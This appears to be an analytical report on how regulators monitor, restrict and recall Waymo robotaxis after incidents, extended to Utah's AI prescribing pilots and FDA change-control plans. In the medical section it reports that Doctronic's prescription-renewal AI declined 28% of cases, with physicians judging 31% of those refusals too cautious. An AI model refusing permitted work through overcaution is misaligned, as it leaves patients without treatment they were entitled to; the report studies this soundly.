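Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 99% of unfamiliar encounters and 1% of ordinary ones. In a million encounters, it raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. If every alarm makes a car stop or call for help, this happens about 100 times for each unfamiliar encounter. For even half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary encounter in 10,000.

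False alarms do less harm if the response is mild, such as slowing down or choosing another route. But a detector would not have helped in San Antonio, because the car had already detected the water and then responded wrongly.

### Remote staff when every car calls

Remote staff can often quickly recognize situations that a car's software cannot, but their numbers are suited to ordinary days and may be too low in rare conditions. Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote staff it has per car, according to SFCTA, but the hearing established that it has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

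Suppose 70 remote assistants serve 800 cars and each request takes a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute and keeps 13 assistants busy. In a blackout, each car reaches a dark traffic signal after every four minutes of driving and asks for help. The assistants can answer only 70 requests a minute, so at any moment 280 cars are driving, 70 are getting help, and the other 450 are waiting at junctions, each for more than six minutes.

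| Change | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|
| None | 450 |
| Twice as many assistants | 100 |
| Half as many requests from each car | 170 |
| Both | 0 |

Waymo's blackout marking reduces requests for human checks and costs far less than employing another 70 people for an event that may happen once in several years. San Francisco's supervisors wanted Waymo to be able to call in many more staff in an emergency. Waymo probably needs to do both, because fewer requests mean less human checking, and extra staff could handle the junctions where a check still matters.

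Remote help can also fail completely. Smith notes that if the power cut had disabled the mobile networks, the cars could not have received any assistance. He also raises the possibility that a car's own software might reject an assistant's suggestion.

California's April 2026 rules set qualifications and training for remote staff and require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV. This time limit should prevent another 53-minute hold. But the department's announcement includes no limit on how long a car may wait in a traffic lane for an answer from its own company.

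### Emergency exclusion zones

Under the same rules, local emergency officials can draw a zone on a map and send it electronically to the companies, which have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. If a company's cars break the restriction, the department can limit or suspend its permit.

This improves on a hotline because an official sends one message and doesn't have to wait for anyone to answer the phone. It also gives cities a power over robotaxis that they lacked in December 2025. It should work well for a burning building or a burst water main.

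An order to clear a zone would have worked less well in the blackout. The company has two minutes to issue the order, but the cars may take much longer to get out. Hundreds of cars leaving a zone that covered a third of the city would have had to cross the same dark junctions where they were already stuck. An order sent at noon, when the cars were still coping, could have emptied the streets in time. But nobody knew then how long the power would be off, and the utility's estimates proved too optimistic. The zones also depend on a working network and on an official with time to draw one during a disaster.

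So regulators also need to see plans for the whole fleet before an emergency. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for planning that assumes lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and streets full of stranded vehicles.

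The California Public Utilities Commission took a small step in this direction by asking Waymo about disruptions before the August 2026 approval. Waymo described its incident teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to passengers, but a written description does not prove that these measures would work. A regulator could require a drill in which the company simulates its entire fleet with every traffic light dark and every car requesting help, then repeats the simulation with the network down. The regulator could then compare the number of blocked junctions with a limit.

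### People also fail in rare conditions

Defenders of robotaxis argue that human drivers do no better in emergencies. After the outage, Fortune (2025) reported an online debate about whether the cars were wrong to be cautious, given how chaotically people behave in a crisis. The city had advised residents to stay at home, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. Human drivers also drive into floods, often past warning signs.

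The objection is partly fair. It would be unreasonable to ban a car for failing in a storm that most human drivers can't handle either, especially if it crashes much less often than they do in normal weather. Nobody was hurt in the San Antonio flood, and two alarming incidents do not outweigh a record of 271 million miles.

But human drivers fail in more varied ways than driverless cars. Some stop at a dark junction and others drive through, and a police officer can wave or shout at them to move. A driver who misjudges a flood does not cause 3,790 others to make the same mistake. In San Francisco, emergency crews had to move at least two driverless cars themselves because there was no driver to do it.

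Because self-driving cars share software, a company can correct every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers. Waymo restricted all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the San Antonio flood, whereas safety campaigns have spent decades telling people not to drive into water. A month later, the Atlanta flood exposed a weakness in that correction that affected the whole fleet.

No good measurement exists of how human drivers and robotaxis compare in such events. In its filing, Waymo counted its own long stops during the blackout, but nobody counted how many human drivers blocked a junction for two minutes or more. The city could start by using its ambulance records to work out how many minutes each kind of vehicle delayed ambulance crews that night.

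## Monitoring, restricting and recalling vehicles after approval

Some faults will get past every test and safety case and show up only on public roads. Usually, the company then reports what happened, the regulator investigates, and one of them restricts the cars. The company repairs the software, somebody checks the repair, and the restriction ends. Waymo and its regulators have gone through these steps several times since late 2025, and checking the repair has been the weakest step.

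### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires every company that runs an automated driving system in the United States to report crashes, and to report the more serious ones within five days. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, sent the formal report on 28 January, and said the child had minor injuries.

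The order covers crashes, so a company does not have to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows that the agency opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 because of a media report about one car. Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week at the time, NHTSA reasoned that there had very likely been other incidents. Waymo had detected one through its own monitoring on 22 September.

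California's April 2026 rules require companies to report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and system failures as well as collisions, and to report how many miles their vehicles drive, according to the California DMV. The mileage may be the most useful item, because nobody can calculate how often events occur per mile without it. Police can also send a company a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The DMV is phasing in some of the provisions over several months.

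### Signals that come before a crash

A change in the software shows up much sooner in counts of common events than in counts of rare ones. Waymo's three serious crashes in 271 million miles amount to about one every 23 weeks, at 4 million miles a week. If its cars also braked hard once every 10,000 miles, they would do so 400 times a week. That count would typically vary by about 20 either way by chance, so a jump to 480 after an update would stand out within a week.

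Hard braking is an ambiguous signal, though. A car should brake hard when that is needed to avoid hitting a child, and engineers could reduce the number of hard stops by making the car brake later. A regulator would have to look at what the cars were braking for.

The number of immobilised cars is easier to interpret, and the San Francisco blackout would have shown up in it at once. But a company could lower that number too, by letting its cars keep driving when they should stop.

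Traffic violations have the advantage that people outside the company can count them. Austin's school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Those cameras are the main reason anyone knows how often Waymos illegally passed the buses. A district without cameras might record no violations and conclude that it had no problem.

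### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

Less than a month after that repair, on 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

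Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. The company started updating cars on 16 June and filed the recall the next day, when it could describe the remedy to NHTSA only in outline. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June. Federal law does not require NHTSA to approve a repair before the cars go back.

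The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Those three probably involved the cars that, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame.

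The next day, according to Rivers, another Waymo tried to pass a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280. It moved onto the shoulder to overtake, and police had to block it. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls never having heard of the practice before moving to California but slowing down anyway, because an officer swerving with lights on clearly did not want to be passed.

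On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving in California, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers both Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). When the news came out on 17 November, Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been driving on them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

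Two days later Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy at the end of November was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars for that problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

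Press reports give different numbers of vehicles for these cases, partly because each filing covers a different group of cars.

| NHTSA action | Date | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Recall over school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Recall over flooded roads | Spring 2026 | 3,791 |
| Recall over freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 |
| Query into the school-bus repair | November 2026 | 2,895 |
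| Recalls over closed lanes and manual traffic control | November 2026 | 4,488 each |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* repeats a press figure of 3,871 for the November recalls. A reporter probably carried this over from June, when the total was exactly the same. Rivers's figure of 4,488 is more plausible, because the November recalls cover Waymo's sixth-generation system as well as its fifth.

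### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped for school buses but drove on before loading had finished.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Waymo programs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. That feature had caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August changed a different part of the system, which predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, so the car moved off, committing a traffic violation. No permit rule in Texas or California would have required Waymo to show that release to a regulator first.

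Waymo released a software fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. The company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan on whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

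From the outside, the car appears to have done what the repair was supposed to make it do. It stopped and waited, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. The recall had addressed one cause of passing school buses, and the same violation happened again for a different reason. There may have been other causes from the start. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that Austin's cameras recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect it recalled.

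Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January. That supports Waymo's claim that people are no better than its vehicles, but a careful and competent driver would have waited.

Education Week (2026) reported that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were being picked up or dropped off. Waymo did not agree to suspend its Austin service. The NTSB opened an investigation in January. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years.

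### What "most came after the fix" means

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a "recall query", which examines whether a repair was adequate. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025 (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)).

This is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the cars may have driven much more after the update than before it. There were about 13 school weeks between the start of term and the end of the update, and about 35 afterwards if NHTSA counted up to the opening of the query. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled over that time. If weekly mileage after the update averaged 1.5 times its earlier level, the cars had about four times as many chances to pass a bus after the fix as before it.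 Half of the violations would then have come after the fix even if violations per mile had fallen by 75%.

Violations in Austin appear to have become less frequent but did not stop. There were 19 up to 14 November, or about 1.5 a week. By late January the district had counted 23, according to Education Week, which is four more in about seven school weeks, or 0.6 a week. If the rate had not changed, there would be only about a 4% chance of so few. But four violations in seven weeks are consistent with a true rate as high as 1.3 a week, which would be hardly any improvement.

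It is not even clear which violations happened before the update and which happened after. The district told NHTSA of five violations in November after Waymo had updated its software. The running totals suggest that at least three of them happened by 14 November, when some cars had not yet received the update.

The number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered before and after the software repair would settle whether the repair worked. NHTSA asked for this number in December 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has marked even the total number of incidents as confidential, so the public cannot calculate the rate of incidents.

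Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, and if monitoring by cameras and police was as close as before, it is good evidence that violations have fallen sharply. At Austin's original rate, the cars would have committed about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Having none in that time would put the rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was. NHTSA could quickly check Waymo's claim against footage from the bus cameras.

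### How many clean weeks are enough

Suppose there were two violations a week before a repair, which is about the rate of the closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 9 November 2026. To show that the repair has at least halved that rate, the company has to rule out a rate above one a week. By the 3/n rule, three weeks without a violation are enough, provided the cars drive as much as before and in similar conditions.

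Halving the rate is a lenient standard when the violation is driving into places where people are working. The table shows what stricter standards would require and how often a good repair would pass, since even a good repair may allow an occasional violation.

| Rate to rule out | Clean weeks needed | Chance of passing if the repair removes 90% of violations | Chance if it removes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
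| Half the old rate | 3 | 55% | 94% |
| A quarter | 6 | 30% | 89% |
| A tenth | 15 | 5% | 74% |

A test that a repair cutting the violation rate by 90% would fail nearly half the time is harsh if the regulator only wants the rate halved. A 4.7-week test that allows one violation gives the same confidence, and the same repair would pass it three times out of four.

Thirteen cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May, but on only three dates. Like the stops in the blackout, these incidents were not independent, so the 13 entries amount to roughly three pieces of evidence.

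Waymo's recall documents apparently list no closed-lane incidents from 25 June to 1 October, though incidents then resumed. Those 14 weeks are weaker evidence that the June repair helped than a comparison with the spring's 13 incidents suggests, because the 13 fell on only three days in about 27 weeks of freeway rides before the May pause. At that rate, one day with incidents every nine weeks, unimproved software would have about a 20% chance of going 14 weeks without an incident. Waymo also mentioned other spring events without describing them, and counting those would make the 14 weeks somewhat better evidence.

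### Getting evidence while the cars are off the road

A ban prevents incidents but also ends the driving needed to accumulate incident-free weeks. Waymo has no driverless cars on freeways now, so the method in the table would never produce a result. Test cars with safety drivers could provide the evidence, but at a tenth of the previous mileage, they would need thirty weeks instead of three.

Counting closures instead of weeks avoids this problem. Suppose the fleet had met 1,000 freeway closures a week and mishandled two, a failure rate of 0.2%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1%, half as high, would take 3,000 closures without a failure. Highway departments plan many closures in advance, so Waymo could send its test cars to them. Twenty cars that each met ten closures a night would reach 3,000 in 15 nights. The DMV's order appears to allow this, since it restricts the deployment and driverless-testing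 permits but not testing with a safety driver.

Simulation should come first. Engineers can replay every recorded incident with the new software, and a repair that fails any of them is not ready. Passing them all is much weaker evidence that it is ready, so the regulator would also want tests on unseen cases, such as cones set further apart, a missing sign, or a lane that closes in the rain. Three hundred such cases without a failure would put the failure rate below 1%, but at 1,000 closures a week that could still mean ten incidents a week.

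A traffic break is harder to test this way. Hogan argues that driving is partly a social activity, in which people improvise and read one another's intentions, and that there will be endless situations like this one. A company can stage a hundred traffic breaks on a track and learn whether its cars now handle them, but it will learn less about how the cars would respond to the next thing an officer invents.

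The company should also have to explain the cause of the fault, even though nobody can fully interpret a neural network. Waymo's account of the school-bus fault was specific enough to test by replaying the scene with the old and new predictions and checking whether the car moves off. But the January violation shows that correctly explaining one cause does not address the others. A regulator should therefore judge the repair by whether cars stay stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm. A failure should count whether the software or a remote assistant caused it.

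The repair can also create new risks. The June software gives construction zones priority over other freeway hazards. That is presumably right when cones mark a real closure, but a car that mistakes a few stray cones for one may slow sharply in fast traffic. California now requires reports of hard braking on freeways, which would be the obvious place to check for this.

### When the company holds the evidence

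All of this depends on honest records. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it tried to pull over.

The DMV said that Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found instead that employees had tried to play the full video over a bad connection, and had not mentioned the dragging when the picture froze. In both accounts, the DMV left the meeting without knowing about the dragging.

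On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, on top of the $500,000 it paid over the false report. Losing the permits, and the trust that went with them, did far more harm than the fines, which were trivial next to the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into the business. General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

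A human driver started the crash, and the dragging came from the car's fallback maneuver, which was designed to get it out of traffic. Engineers could fix that, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to do so. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, it might well have faced only a short restriction, though this is a guess. Companies seem to have reached the same conclusion, and Waymo now files recalls for incidents where nobody was hurt.

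In December 2025, NHTSA wrote to Waymo asking for detailed records, which made it less likely that a frozen video would hide what happened. The agency asked for footage from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it ended, and for all video of any remote assistant's involvement. It also asked for the car's planned path, the movements the car had predicted for everyone nearby, and a short explanation of each decision. If the video did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the software. NHTSA also requested every relevant test and software change, including changes planned for the next 120 days.

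This is close to the best a regulator can do without inspecting the network. The penalties for a poor answer are modest. A company that refuses to answer can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, or about $10 million for ignoring one request for a year, and fines for a related series of violations are capped at about $139 million. Waymo can also only report incidents it knows about. If a car never recognised the bus, its log may contain nothing to search for, which is another reason the cameras on the buses are valuable.

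### Fines, limits, suspensions and recalls

| Tool | What it changes on the road | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic ticket or fine | Nothing directly | Too small to matter to a large company |
| Limit on roads, area, hours, speed or weather | Keeps the cars out of the dangerous situation | Works only if the regulator can draw a line around the problem |
| Limit on fleet size | Fewer incidents, and fewer cars failing together | Each car drives as badly as before |
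| Suspension | Stops all driverless driving | Removes the good driving with the bad |
| Recall | Obliges the company to repair the fault | The company designs the repair and first judges whether it works |

Nineteen of Austin's $300 tickets come to $5,700, and no company with thousands of robotaxis will change its software for that. The tickets are still worth issuing because each one creates a dated public record that the company did not write. California's notices of noncompliance should create the same kind of record.

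Limits are the most useful tool when the danger has a clear boundary in place or time, as it does on freeways. School buses go nearly everywhere, but only at certain times. If they load and unload for two hours each morning and two each afternoon on 175 days, they do so for 700 hours, or 8% of the year. Keeping Waymo off Austin's streets during those hours would have ended the violations at once, but it would also have removed the service when many people want it. Keeping the cars off only the streets on bus routes would have disrupted the service less. Away from the freeway, the traffic-break problem has no such boundary, since an officer can take over any junction at any time.

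Since April 2026, the California DMV has also been able to cap the size of a fleet. A cap is a crude way to deal with a specific fault, but it works well for a company that is growing faster than it fixes faults. Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans to increase its fleet to 20,000 cars. If each car kept failing at its current rate, a fleet that size would have about four and a half times as many incidents as the current fleet of 4,488.

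Waymo owns all its cars and updates them remotely, so none went back to a garage for a recall. In the recalls over school buses and manual traffic control, every car had the new software before Waymo filed. A recall still legally requires the company to describe the defect in public, and NHTSA can later ask whether the remedy was adequate, as it is doing with the school buses. But a recall alone does not take cars off the road while a fault is still unrepaired. In the freeway case, the DMV's order and Waymo's own pause did that.

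### Restricting a fleet that rarely crashes

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so restricting its cars may not make anyone safer. As with the pauses for storms, some riders will travel with human drivers instead. Others will take a Waymo on city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Hogan supports the pause but doubts that the car at the traffic break would have done much harm.

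However, the crash record is a poor defence in this case because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo's cars may drive very well on freeways, but the 95% figure is not evidence of that. The absence of collisions is not very reassuring either, because eleven incidents without one are consistent with a chance of up to 24% that the next car to enter a closed lane hits something. The people in its way would be road workers, who rely on the cones to keep traffic out.

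Suppose, for illustration, that a freeway ban moves half a million miles a week from Waymo's cars to human drivers. If human drivers have one injury crash every two million freeway miles and Waymo's cars have half as many, the ban causes one extra injury crash every eight weeks. It also prevents two incursions a week, or 16 over the same period. The ban therefore prevents more injuries than it causes if more than about 6% of incursions would injure somebody. The true figure could easily be above or below 6%, and no one has the data to say which.

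When the numbers are this uncertain, the decision should rest on other considerations. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that construction zones are common on American freeways, and that a service that can't reliably detect them wasn't ready to drive there. That is harsh, since the cars must have passed many such zones without trouble, but the article is right that a company should expect to encounter them. The restriction is also narrow, because it doesn't affect Waymo's city driving, where its good record comes from. Suspending the whole fleet would have been much harder to justify.

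The strongest reason for the order is that the voluntary approach had already failed twice. Waymo restricted its own freeway driving in April and again in May, and decided for itself when to resume. Both times, its cars later drove into closed lanes. Its committees acted fast and probably in good faith, but they were judging their own repair, and the company wanted to resume its freeway service.

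### Getting permission back

A restriction is itself a conditional rule, so it should say what ends it. A rule for restoring permission would need to contain:

- the result the repair must achieve, such as staying out of closed lanes, whatever the cause of the failure;
- the exact software version, with a fresh check if it changes before the cars return;
- simulated and staged tests that include cases the regulator has chosen;
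- a number of real encounters the cars must handle, and how many failures are allowed;
- a gradual return, for example with safety drivers first and then in one area at night, when most lanes close;
- a count of incidents from someone other than the company;
- a threshold at which the restriction comes back automatically.

According to KQED, California's condition is that Waymo must show the DMV it has taken effective corrective action. This rightly leaves the decision to the DMV, which was the main thing missing from the June return. But the department has announced no standard for "effective", such as a number of closures, a list of tests or a threshold for a new ban. Some flexibility is sensible while Waymo has no permanent remedy. Once it has one, the DMV will have to decide what counts as proof, under pressure from a company that loses money every week. It would do better to publish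 the standard before it sees the results.

The DMV's existing rules require a company that adds a new type of road to its permit to drive 25,000 test miles. Completing that distance without an incident would be weak evidence that a repair had worked. If Waymo's fleet had been driving half a million freeway miles a week in October, two incidents a week would be one every 250,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet with no repair would have a 90% chance of completing 25,000 miles without an incident.

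Even this condition does not apply outside California. Waymo chose to stop using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and it can decide on its own when to resume.

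## Applying the same methods to medical and general-purpose AI

A driverless taxi is easier to regulate from the outside than most AI systems. It does one job, and its serious failures cause collisions, which police, insurers and hospitals record. Regulators can compare its performance with that of the millions of people who drive on the same streets. They can also keep it off freeways, and the one company that runs the whole fleet can stop it within a day.

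These methods don't require anyone to read a neural network, so they should also work for other learned software in a situation similar to that of self-driving vehicles. Medical AI can be quite similar if its task is narrow. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are much less so.

### An AI that prescribes acne cream

Utah is testing AI on a narrow medical task, treating acne. The start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there on 5 October 2026, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and photograph their faces. Software analyses the photos and recommends a treatment, which can include a first prescription, without a doctor's visit.

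Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for one company, Nolla. Nolla may not use the waiver for any service outside its proposal, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm that the software causes.

The pilot has limits much like an ODD, listed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The software may choose only low-risk drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order pills or isotretinoin, a stronger acne drug. "Hard stops" make it block the case or pass it to a person if the patient is under 18, pregnant, breastfeeding or severely affected.

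These stops are fixed rules that an inspector can read, but their inputs are less certain. The pregnancy rule depends on what the patient says, and the severity rule presumably depends on how the software interprets the photos. A rule that relies on a car to detect fog has the same weakness.

The table combines the state's description of the stages with the patient numbers in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

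| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. This staged process resembles the drug-style approval that London and Danks proposed for cars.

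### What 100 and 500 error-free cases would show

If 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the 3/n bound puts the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. With 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. (KSL describes stage 2 as roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600 and the limit to 0.5%.) At 0.6%, a service with 10,000 patients could still give 60 of them the wrong prescription. That would not be tolerable for heart drugs, but it may be for acne cream, since most mistakes would mean irritated skin or a few wasted weeks.

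The pilot requires 95% agreement, which allows up to five disagreements in 100 cases. With exactly five, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. The test is still useful because software that physicians agree with 90% of the time has only a 6% chance of passing, while software at exactly 95% has a 62% chance.

How the company counts agreement matters at least as much as the number of cases. If two physicians each independently approve 95% of prescriptions, about 90% of prescriptions will be approved by both and 99.75% by at least one. The same software would fail if agreement required both physicians' approval and pass easily if it required only one's.

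Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, has already produced this ambiguity. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, or 97% when counting cases in which either the first or a second physician agreed. The AI would meet a 95% threshold only under the second count.

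The condition about hard stops is weaker than it looks. If only four of the first 100 patients should trigger one, and all four do, the software could still miss half of such patients in the long run. Inspectors could learn far more by submitting, for example, 300 invented cases that should each trigger a stop. The state says independent auditors stress-test the guardrails, and those tests could provide the missing evidence.

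"No serious adverse events" shows even less, because serious harm from these creams should be rare. Even if the software caused such harm in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could be much stronger evidence than the live stages, but KSL gives no error rate for them.

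In stage 3, the chance of detecting errors depends on how common they are. If 20 prescriptions in a month are wrong, a 10% sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. If only two are wrong, it has an 81% chance of missing both. Weekly patient check-ins are another safeguard, but they are more likely to reveal a rash than a missed diagnosis.

### Doctors as the human benchmark

The benchmark for self-driving cars is a crash rate, whereas Utah's pilots rely mostly on doctors' opinions, which are quicker to collect but don't measure outcomes directly. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers of the Doctronic pilot agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible comparison, since nobody should expect software to agree with doctors more often than other doctors do. But a reviewer who sees the software's answer first may go along with it. To check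 for this, the state could have some physicians decide from the patient's photos and answers alone, then compare their decisions with the software's.

An AI can also be overcautious despite a high rate of agreement with physicians. Doctronic's AI declined to renew prescriptions in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients, but the 91% figure would then describe an earlier version of the software.

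Utah now requires stronger evidence before Doctronic's AI can advance. The AI originally had to handle 250 prescriptions in total, but now it must handle 250 for each group of medicines. If there were ten equal groups, the old rule could have let a group advance after only 25 prescriptions. Even if the AI made no errors in those 25, its true error rate could still be as high as 11%. With 250 error-free prescriptions, that upper limit falls to 1.2%. California's rules for self-driving cars don't set similar minimums for miles driven in rain or darkness.

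About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. For patients, the relevant comparison is between using Doctronic and going untreated or waiting for an appointment, which agreement rates cannot measure.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's suspension. The state has since set up a working group with the board. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in staged pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, and the pilots are designed to work that way because a doctor who must approve every prescription remains a bottleneck. The objection is strongest where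 mistakes are hard to undo, and Utah has so far excluded controlled drugs and emergency care.

Utah's rule for stopping an AI system is better than California's. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the event automatically returns every prescription to physician review. The state can also end the agreement at any time for any reason. California's DMV has announced no such automatic trigger for Waymo.

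### Approving software changes before anyone makes them

California lets companies change their driving software without amending their permits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees updates to medical device software without approving each one.

A maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, sets out the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their effects (Federal Register, 2024). If the FDA approves the plan, it authorises the device and the planned changes together (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025), so the maker need not apply again for each change. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

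For example, a device might look for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might let the maker retrain the network on new photos and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of cancers in a test set the engineers have never seen, and at least 93% in each skin-tone group. Diagnosing acne as well would be a new purpose outside the plan, so the maker would need to submit a new application.

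The plan should compare each version with the one the FDA originally approved. Suppose it compared each version only with the one before it and allowed a loss of one percentage point. After ten updates that all passed, a device that once found 95% of cancers might find 85%.

A similar plan could have covered the August 2025 release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. Waymo would have told the regulator beforehand which part of the software it intended to change and which tests each version had to pass. This could have prevented the violations only if someone had thought to test a car waiting behind a school bus. Even without that test, the regulator could have criticised the list before the release, instead of receiving a recall report afterwards.

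For routine retraining of driving software, advance approval is probably better than having no rule, as in California, or requiring a full reapplication. It would not suit a change of design, such as replacing separate networks with one end-to-end network, because the old tests may not reveal the new system's weaknesses. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has a provision similar to advance approval for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

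The FDA is considering how to regulate devices built on generative AI, models that write text or create images. It published a discussion paper in August (FDA, 2026), which RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes as "competency-based". The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). An AI like Nolla's would start low on both scales and become more independent at each stage. But the same model could draft a letter or recommend surgery, so its position on the scales depends on how it is used.

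### An operational design domain for a general model

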